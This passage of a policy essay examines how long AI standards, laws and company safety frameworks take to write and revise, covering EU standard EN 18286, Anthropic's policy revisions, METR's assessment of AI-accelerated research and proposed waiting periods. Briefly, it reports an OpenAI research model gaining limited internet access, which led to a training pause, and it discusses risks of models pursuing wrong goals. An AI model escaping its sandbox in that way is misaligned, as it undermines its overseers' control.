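Obernolte told the House committee that "no one wants this to go on for ten years". In February 2026 he called the ban "a messaging amendment" that he had never expected to get out of committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He had wanted to push Congress to write a national law. If his account is true, nobody had seriously worked out how long the ban should last, although it came within one chamber's vote of becoming law.

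## Standards bodies and the time a standard takes

Legislators who keep test methods and numbers out of a statute often expect a standards body to supply them. For example, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and leaves most of the detail to European standards. This keeps the rules up to date only if the standards body can write and revise its text faster than the legislature can, which it usually can't.

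### From proposal to periodic review

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international AI standards together through a joint committee called SC 42. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI. Under their common rules, a project goes through these stages.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
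|---|---|---|
| Proposal | committee members vote on whether to start | up to 12 weeks |
| Drafting | a working group of experts writes the text | no fixed limit |
| Committee review | national bodies comment until they broadly agree | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry | all national members vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | members cast a final yes-or-no vote | 8 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC edit and release the text | a few weeks |
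| Periodic review | members vote to keep, revise or withdraw it | at least every five years |

A draft passes the enquiry if two-thirds of the committee's active members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it. If it passes without needing technical changes, the committee can skip the final vote.

An ISO committee chooses a target of 18, 24 or 36 months for each project, and ISO says a standard usually takes about three years. The three votes take 32 weeks of that, so most of the time goes to drafting and answering comments. SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, took about four years, from 2018 to July 2022.

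Seeking consensus causes much of the delay. In standards work, consensus means that no important group maintains a serious objection, so a company or country that dislikes one clause can hold up the whole text until somebody finds a compromise. The experts are also volunteers, paid by their employers. Standards work comes second to their jobs, and weeks can pass between meetings. Before each vote, every national body has to consult its own committee of companies, officials and researchers.

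A standard that takes three years to write and stays unchanged until its first periodic review five years later needs a planning horizon of eight years. A committee can start a revision earlier, but the revision has to go through most of the same stages, so even a quick one probably takes about two years.

### How a European standard gets legal force

The European stages are similar, except that the European Commission starts and finishes the process. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European bodies: CEN, CENELEC (which covers electrical products) and ETSI (which covers telecommunications). A committee writes a draft, national members run a public enquiry and then vote, and the Commission checks the result against the law. If it approves, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

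A text becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect only when the European Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. Companies can prove compliance in other ways, but they must then do more to prove it themselves. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after publication, and the Commission can withdraw the reference.

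### The AI Act standards

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | the Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| February 2025 | Commission officials review all the drafts |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | the Commission revises its request and sets a deadline of August 2025 |
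| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| October 2025 | they adopt emergency measures |
| July 2026 | they publish the first standard, EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gains legal effect |

The Commission made its request 14 months before the EU published the final Act, so the experts had to start writing standards for a law that lawmakers were still negotiating. Starting early was a reasonable risk, since waiting would have left even less time, but it probably led to some rewriting.

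The drafts were still far from ready in February 2025, two months before the first deadline. About a dozen officials reviewed them and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of each standard, and how the standards fitted together. A committee normally settles such questions early.

By autumn 2025 the two bodies' technical boards had decided to change the procedure. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that proposals for new projects were postponed on 30 September, although the board accepted that some of them met a real demand. In October the boards allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard straight after a positive enquiry vote, without the separate final vote. They also gave six delayed drafts to a small group of experts to finish. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, they aimed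 to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026.

The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, did not use the shortcut of skipping the formal vote. Its 12-week public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Lumenova AI (2025), a compliance software company. The vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Skipping it would have saved about two months on a project that was already more than a year late.

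Accounts of the publication date differ because there were two publications. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard on 12 July 2026 and released it that summer. The Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal on 14 October, which Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital rules, gives as the date the standard entered into force. Between the two publications, a company could buy and follow the standard but had no presumption of compliance.

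EN 18286 sets out how a provider of high-risk AI should organise its work, including governance, documentation and control of a system over its whole life. It mainly covers Article 17 of the Act, one of eight articles in the Commission's revised request, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything" is too strong. The other articles cover subjects including data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The standards for those were still in development as of October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

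Lawmakers postponed the first high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 partly because of these delays, and the new date may still be too early. EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about 50 weeks after its enquiry began. A draft that enters its enquiry in early December 2026 and moves at the same speed would be published in the second half of November 2027, leaving companies about two weeks to adopt it. Skipping the final vote would give them perhaps two more months.

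The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, although the duties on their developers have applied since August 2025. If it requested one now and the process took as long as it did for EN 18286, about 41 months from request to legal effect, the first standard would take effect in spring 2030. Even at the older, slower pace of AI progress, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow almost 60-fold in that time. Waiting therefore makes sense for standards that would prescribe particular tests, but less so for standards on documenting models or reporting incidents, which could start from existing practice.

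### The Cyber Resilience Act as a comparison

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of software and connected products, such as routers and smart locks. The European Commission requested standards for it in February 2025, and the first was published on 18 November 2026, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That took 21 months, compared with 38 months from the request for AI standards to the publication of EN 18286.

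Most of that gap disappears if we count from the publication of each final law, which was 12 July 2024 for the AI Act and 20 November 2024 for the Cyber Resilience Act. In both cases the first standard followed almost exactly two years later. So the AI committee may not have been unusually slow, and the early request may have saved it less time than the Commission hoped.

Two laws are too few to show how fast standards are normally written, and cybersecurity experts had a head start from decades of existing standards. Their hardest work may also lie ahead. As with AI, the first standard covers how to organise the work. It contains general principles for designing, maintaining and retiring products, and more than 30 other standards are in preparation, including detailed ones for particular products.

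### The October 2026 proposal

In its June 2025 evaluation of the EU's standardisation law, the Commission drew attention to the slow pace of standard-setting (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Delays there were already on its "Terrible Ten" list of the worst barriers in the single market.

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law. It estimates that the changes together would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the main changes would:

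- set clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests
- let companies use interim documents to help show compliance while the full standard is unfinished
- allow wider use of specifications from outside the European system, under safeguards
- let other standards organisations join the technical work when a need is urgent or highly specialised
- clarify when the Commission may write "common specifications" itself as a fallback.

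Clearer deadlines would probably help least, since CEN and CENELEC missed two clear ones for the AI Act. Interim documents look more promising for AI because companies could start using a partial text, and its drafters could see where it fails before finalizing it.

The proposal comes too late for the AI Act's first high-risk duties. Parliament and the Council still have to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). If they take the 20 months an EU law takes on average, they will finish in mid-2028. The Commission does not expect its reform to solve the system's immediate difficulties, according to *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium. The agency worries that if the Commission writes more specifications itself in the meantime, it will create fragmentation and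 uncertainty just before the rules change again.

Four years is still a long time for AI. If a standard stays in place for five years, the reform shortens its required horizon from eleven years to nine. The reform would help more if the Commission also made existing standards quicker to revise.

### Speed and openness

Faster procedures can leave less room for outsiders. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes Europe's AI standards committees as heavily skewed towards the tech industry, with companies writing rules for their own products in private. The group later complained to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make minutes and working documents public, and require consultants to name their clients.

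The Commission replied that it does not hold this information. The online platform that JTC 21 uses lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and CEN and CENELEC regard their working documents as confidential. The Commission also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude the AI companies whose engineers know the subject best. It cited a 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. That figure does not settle the dispute, because an "independent" consultant may work mainly for companies. The campaigners therefore want consultants to name their clients.

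In April, the European Ombudsman had her staff ask the Commission whether it could legally require more transparency from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards and is working to involve civil society, but suggested ways for it to press the bodies to be more open. Two days later, she publicly repeated her call for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

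Some of the emergency measures do reduce participation to save time. When a small group drafts the text, most experts can only comment on it, and without a final vote, national members lose their last chance to reject it. But publishing minutes and affiliations would take little time, so most of what the campaigners want would not slow the work much.

A long process also excludes people. The Commission reported in its reply that the groups it funds to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment struggle mainly with how long standards take and what participation costs. The grants are modest. The trade unions' representative, for example, gets about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not just AI. A company with a standards department can send an expert to meetings for six years much more easily than a consumer group can.

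The October proposal is meant to serve both aims by adding stronger duties to include small firms, civil society and academics. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, welcomes the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation of small businesses. Small firms already have some say in the AI work, since Small Business Standards chairs the working group that developed the quality management standard.

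### Faster documents and what they give up

Standards bodies and governments have several quicker alternatives to a full standard.

| Document | Who approves it | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC technical specification | two-thirds of the committee members who vote | no vote by all national members |
| EU common specification | the Commission, with a committee of member states | agreement among the technical experts |
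| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | independent experts write it and EU bodies assess it | presumption of compliance |
| NIST zero draft | nobody outside NIST | any status as a standard |

A technical specification suits a subject that experts do not yet understand well enough for a full standard. ISO reviews it after three years instead of five, so its lead time and service period are shorter. But under current EU law, only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard, so a company that follows a technical specification gets no presumption of compliance. The interim documents in the Commission's proposal are meant to fill that gap.

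Common specifications do bring that presumption, and the AI Act lets the Commission write them if standards are late or inadequate. But the Commission wants to keep the experts' consensus behind the rules, and it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications for the AI Act, though it might issue guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI took less time to produce than any of the AI Act standards. Independent experts began drafting it in autumn 2024, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. That was ten weeks late and only three weeks before the duties applied. The code covers transparency, copyright and safety, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. The Commission treats it as comparable in practice to a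 harmonised standard, but the European Parliament points out that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. Signing is voluntary, and Meta publicly refused. It still has to comply with the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

The US standards institute NIST is trying to shorten the drafting stage. Under a pilot project announced in 2025, NIST staff collect ideas from the public, write a preliminary text called a "zero draft", and pass it to a private standards body to develop. Early topics include documenting models and datasets, and testing AI systems. A good zero draft could save months of argument over an outline, but it has no authority, and the standards body still has to reach consensus and hold its votes.

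### What lasts in a standard

Different kinds of content in a standard age at very different rates. A rule that someone other than the developers must approve a release does not depend on how the model works, so it could last ten years. Vocabulary lasts fairly well. SC 42 published its AI vocabulary four months before ChatGPT appeared and later began an amendment on generative AI. Most of the old definitions remained usable, and the committee could add new ones without starting again.

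Test methods become outdated much faster. METR's January 2026 task set was nearly saturated within about two months. If a standards committee had written that set into a standard that took three years to draft, the tests would have been useless long before publication. A numerical limit tied to a particular test, such as a pass mark, becomes outdated at least as fast as the test, and can do so sooner if developers train their models to pass.

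The Commission judges the AI Act's standards against a checklist under which requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests should be reproducible. This is sensible because a company needs to know whether it has complied. But the easiest way to meet the checklist is to name an exact test and an exact limit, which are the parts of a standard most likely to go out of date. The quality management standard avoided much of this problem because it concerns how a company works, but the standards on accuracy and robustness can't avoid it so easily.

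A committee could limit the standard to rules for choosing and replacing tests, and name the current tests in a separate list that a small group of experts could revise every few months. The rules might require, for example, that a test still separate the best models from weaker ones, and would specify who has to replace it when it no longer does. The standard would then last longer, but companies would be less certain about next year's tests, and whoever controls the list would have a lot of power.

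### ISO/IEC 42001 as a test case

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and routines that govern how an organisation builds or uses AI. The organisation has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It can then pay an outside auditor to certify that it does so. The standard is structured much like ISO's older standards on quality and information security, and does not prescribe a model test or a limit on computing power.

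The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 have remained applicable so far, even as AI has moved from chatbots to agents that work on software projects for days. A company releasing an agent still needs to assess the risks and name someone responsible. Anthropic, whose models changed greatly over this period, obtained certification in January 2025.

The standard lasts partly because it leaves so much for companies to decide. Two companies can both be certified even if one runs demanding safety tests and the other runs weak ones, provided each follows its own documented process. Customers can therefore learn from a certificate that a company has a process for managing AI, but little about whether a particular model is safe.

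A durable standard may still not suit a particular law. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality management standard but concluded that it was unsuitable, because the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for. Broadly, ISO's management standards treat risk as uncertainty that may affect an organisation's aims, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. Changes in AI did not cause this mismatch, and a longer planning horizon would not have prevented it. Europe had to write EN 18286 instead, and companies that sell in several markets may now need to follow both standards.

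## AI companies: release cycles, safety reviews and pauses

AI companies decide much faster than legislatures or standards bodies. Anthropic released a new leading model nine times between March 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) and February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6). The first three gaps between releases averaged about four months, and the last three about two.

A release decision also applies for only a short time. If a company finds a fault in a model that runs on its own servers, it can restrict or withdraw the model within days, and a successor usually arrives within months. Suppose a company tests a model for three months, and it then remains the company's top model for another three. The company needs to plan six months ahead, and forecasts of the task time horizon stay accurate to within a factor of two for about that long. Releases are therefore among the few AI decisions with a planning horizon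 short enough for these forecasts to cover. Models with published weights are an exception, because nobody can recall the copies.

Staff usually start using a model before customers do. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, with access at first limited to selected partners. Safety reviews done only at release miss this period, when a model may already be helping to build its successor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, therefore also covers unreleased models, apparently including one called only "Model 2".

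Safeguards take longer to prepare than releases. Anthropic described its planned protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons in October 2024 and switched them on in May 2025. In those seven months it also released two leading models. A company that plans only as far as its next release will start work on safeguards too late.

### Anthropic's policy and its revisions

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI. The first version of Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability and the protections each one required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it reached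 a level without the protections in place.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests at least every three months. After the first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that teams had used the extra days to improve the tests and that a tight schedule encouraged rushed work. The delay hardly matters, and the explanation is plausible, since the company also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. But a longer interval lets models improve more between tests.

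Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. It also keeps a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. One goal, set in February with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic met that goal on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

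The table lists every version. The last column is a judgement.

| Version | In effect from | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | first version | |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | tests every six months, no fixed safety margin, new threshold for AI research | mostly looser |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | more thresholds, but no promise to define the next level's tests early | mixed |
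| 2.2 | May 2025 | security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | no pause commitment, but risk reports and a roadmap | looser on stopping, stricter on reporting |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | clearer threshold for AI research | little change |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust can request outside reviews | stricter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | mixed |
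| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | narrower threshold for AI research, disclosure of redactions | mixed |

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times in just over three years. The first revision came after 13 months, but the four after version 3.0 came within 19 weeks. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

Some changes are hard to classify as looser or stricter. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The current wording requires a more capable model, one that could replace a scarce, world-leading specialist, but less damage, which need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

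### Updating or retreating

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment, but later warmed to it. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and stop when necessary, which by its own account would have let less careful rivals set the pace. It could keep the commitment and use an escape clause, already in a footnote of the old policy, that allowed weaker protections if competitors had weaker ones. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the third, because a promise a company won't keep misleads people. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive protections or a pause.

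In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. The dates of some revisions support this reading. Version 2.2 loosened a security standard eight days before Anthropic switched that standard on. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Version 3.0, which followed two weeks later, had no such threshold.

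Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on that risk voluntarily, so it did not escape the work entirely. Overall, critics are right that the commitments that could have stopped a model tended to get weaker, but defenders are right that those on reporting mostly got stronger. There is also some evidence for Williams and Freund's point about incentives. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its remaining threshold for AI research. It might have been slower to announce this if doing so had required a pause.

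A company that can rewrite a policy in a month needs little foresight when drafting it, because it can correct mistakes quickly. But outsiders can rely on the policy only until the next revision. A legislature that leaves the details of safety to company policies gets rules that keep up with the technology but has no guarantee that they will still apply next year.

### How much warning a test has to give

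If a company starts preparing safeguards only once a model is dangerous, they will be ready too late, so its tests need to trigger preparation at a lower level of capability. The gap between that level and the dangerous one is the safety margin. It has to be large enough that models don't become dangerous in the time until the next test plus the time needed to prepare safeguards.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy set a margin in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase and set the alarm at least sixfold below the danger level. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alarm and its effective compute then grows fourfold before the next test, which leaves a margin of 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5-fold.

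How long that lasts depends on the pace of progress. A footnote in the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustrative baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, 1.5-fold growth takes about ten weeks. If progress becomes twice as fast, which Anthropic counts as 81-fold growth a year, it takes about five weeks. Anthropic took at least seven months to put its protections into use after publishing the plan for them, so in the worst case the margin would have been far too small unless preparation had started before the alarm.

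Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in 2024. Its tests in one area had never been designed to establish it, and it thought the science too immature to say what the right margin was. That was honest, but a company still needs some margin, even a rough one. For a capability that doubles at a steady pace, the alarm level is:

alarm level = danger level ÷ 2^((test interval + preparation time) ÷ doubling time)

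With tests every six months and seven months of preparation, the company needs 13 months of warning. At METR's older doubling time of about seven months, it has to set its warning threshold at just over a quarter of the danger level. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the threshold has to be about a twelfth of that level. For example, if a company decided that a model able to do 100-hour hacking tasks was too dangerous to release without new safeguards, it would have to start preparing once a test showed that its models could do eight-hour ones.

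Such an early alarm will often be false, because progress may slow or the danger may also require some other ability. A company can reduce the problem by preparing safeguards before test results show they are needed. This costs money, and some of the work will prove unnecessary, but it shortens the warning time needed from the tests by months.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. The April 2025 version has two levels of danger, "High" and "Critical". Models need adequate safeguards before release if they reach High, and also during development if they reach Critical.

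In its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training after the main run). In the 2025 versions, it commits only to regular testing, but it keeps a form of safety margin, an "alert threshold" meant to signal when a model might become dangerous before the next round of tests.

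All three companies started with a fixed testing interval, and all three have since lengthened or dropped it. Anthropic's explanation, that frequent testing crowded out good testing, may apply to the others too. The companies may also simply have found a fixed interval inconvenient, since they release models every few months.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
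|---|---|---|---|
| Routine review | risk report every three to six months | before each major release | regular tests with an alert threshold |
| Top warning sign for AI that speeds up AI research | progress at twice the earlier pace | a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | progress well above historical rates |
| If rivals are less careful | stronger protections are only a recommendation | may lower its requirements | adoption may depend on what others do |

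The middle row matters for planning because a company whose progress had doubled in speed would have reached Anthropic's threshold but would be well short of OpenAI's highest one, although both companies are worried about the same thing. OpenAI's lower level does cover models that act as a capable research assistant.

OpenAI has since added to its procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, describes written safety arguments and a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. If a company reviews at each stage of a model's life instead of on fixed dates, faster releases bring more frequent reviews. But staff who want to launch a model may press the reviewers to finish quickly.

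### Intervals that outsiders impose

Company policies are voluntary, but outside rules now set some deadlines. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU code of practice binds the companies that sign it.

| Source | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | review the safety framework | at least once a year |
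| California, SB 53 | publish a materially changed framework, with reasons | within 30 days |
| California, SB 53 | send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| California, SB 53 | report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | report a safety incident | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
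| EU code of practice | reassess the safety framework | every 12 months, or sooner if it may no longer be adequate |
| EU code of practice | update the safety report on the company's most capable models | every six months, with some exceptions |
| EU code of practice | report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Williams and Freund think Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the information required by California and the EU code, so one assessment could serve several purposes.

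The California law lets a company replace the three-month schedule with its own, as long as the schedule is reasonable and the company tells the state in writing. A company must follow its published framework, but it can rewrite that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. It can therefore weaken its promises, but it has to do so publicly. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so it can change its Responsible Scaling Policy without triggering the publication requirement.

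The EU code goes further in one respect by requiring signatories to estimate when a model will reach the next level of risk. They can give a range or a set of probabilities, and they have to explain their assumptions. This makes companies state how far ahead they are looking. It also lets regulators compare past estimates with what happened, which could help them judge how much margin a company needs.

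These duties include regular reviews every three to twelve months. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 that September. The drafters could not have known that AI progress was about to speed up.

### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and interviewed around fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

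METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was an index of benchmark results, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This is either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

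METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

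METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version, where its central estimate was just below two and it said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

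Anthropic's threshold is 2, so 1.97 falls just short of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall direction.

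If METR is right about July, almost four months passed between the possible crossing and the announcement. Anthropic allows itself up to six months between risk reports, so a company could have kept to such a schedule and still learned of the crossing too late.

Faster progress in effect lengthens a fixed review interval. The calculation is simple:

interval needed for the same amount of progress = old interval ÷ speed-up

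| Speed-up | Basis | Old-pace progress in six months now | Interval that keeps the old amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | all developers' models | 8.4 months | 4.3 months |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 11.4 months | 3.2 months |
| 2.8 | top of the 95% interval | 16.8 months | 2.1 months |

On the main estimate, a company that thought six months was the right interval between safety reviews in 2024 should now review about every three months (14 weeks). Anthropic originally used a three-month interval but gave it up because it led to rushed work. METR needed 11 weeks for its assessment, so reviews of that depth every 14 weeks would have only three weeks between them.

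Keeping evaluators inside the company permanently is more practical, since they can watch models as they change instead of starting over each time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive reports that the company has begun working with such evaluators and proposes that the law require them (Amodei, 2026). But permanent evaluators may grow close to the people they work with, and Anthropic's redactions show that giving evaluators access does not by itself let the public see what they see.

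### Slowing AI down

Companies and governments could also slow AI progress so that reviews can keep up again. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

OpenAI paused some of its work twice that year. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. Then, from 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In its November post, OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The pauses gave engineers time to fix particular problems, but they lasted only days or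 weeks, so they did little to slow the field.

Amodei's November essay outlines a more regular approach, a law for companies at or near the frontier that would include a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help build the next one. He suggests 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started with 14 days, during which staff can still use the new model for safety and security work, according to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

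Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next models from November to January to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment, or how reliably they act as intended. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Nine months earlier, it had dropped its commitment to pause, partly because stopping alone might leave less careful companies in front. It has now slowed down alone without any rule requiring it, so a company's written commitments seem to be a poor guide to what it will do, which may be more or less than it promised.

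We can roughly estimate how much the waits would achieve by assuming that a company builds a significantly stronger model every six months and that progress stops completely during the wait. The second assumption exaggerates the effect, because researchers would carry on working with older models.

| Wait | New cycle | Fall in pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6.5 months | about 7% |
| 60 days | 8 months | about 25% |
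| 90 days | 9 months | about 33% |
| six months | 12 months | 50% |

On these assumptions, only a six-month wait would undo a doubling of speed. The shorter waits are more useful for giving reviewers time. Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days, so a 14-day wait ends before they finish. A 90-day wait would leave room for an assessment like METR's. Even halving the pace would hardly help a legislature or a standards body, because task length would still grow more than a thousandfold over the course of a six-year standard.

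### Objections to pacing

Supporters and opponents both worry about China. Amodei himself opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Two waits of 60 to 90 days in a year could take up to four to six months off that lead, a large share of it, unless China slowed as well. The loss would be smaller if most research continued during the waits, but the waits would then also slow AI less.

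According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping rules to suit itself. The charge is fair for some parts of the plan, such as the mandatory tests with the power to block a model, because they burden a newcomer more than a rich company. It is weaker for the waiting period, which would restrict whoever had the strongest model and give rivals time to catch up. Investors did not seem to mind the plan, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh.

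Some critics doubt that the companies are sincere about slowing down. When Anthropic earlier suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not consider it a genuine call to slow down. The postponed training run is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and Anthropic could lose its position in six weeks. But Anthropic describes its steps as experiments, and it can end them at any time.

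Support from rivals has not yet led to shared limits. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's first essay in September, but the second met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) in the conservative magazine National Review. Constantin reports that the day before the second essay, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for gains in its Gemini models.

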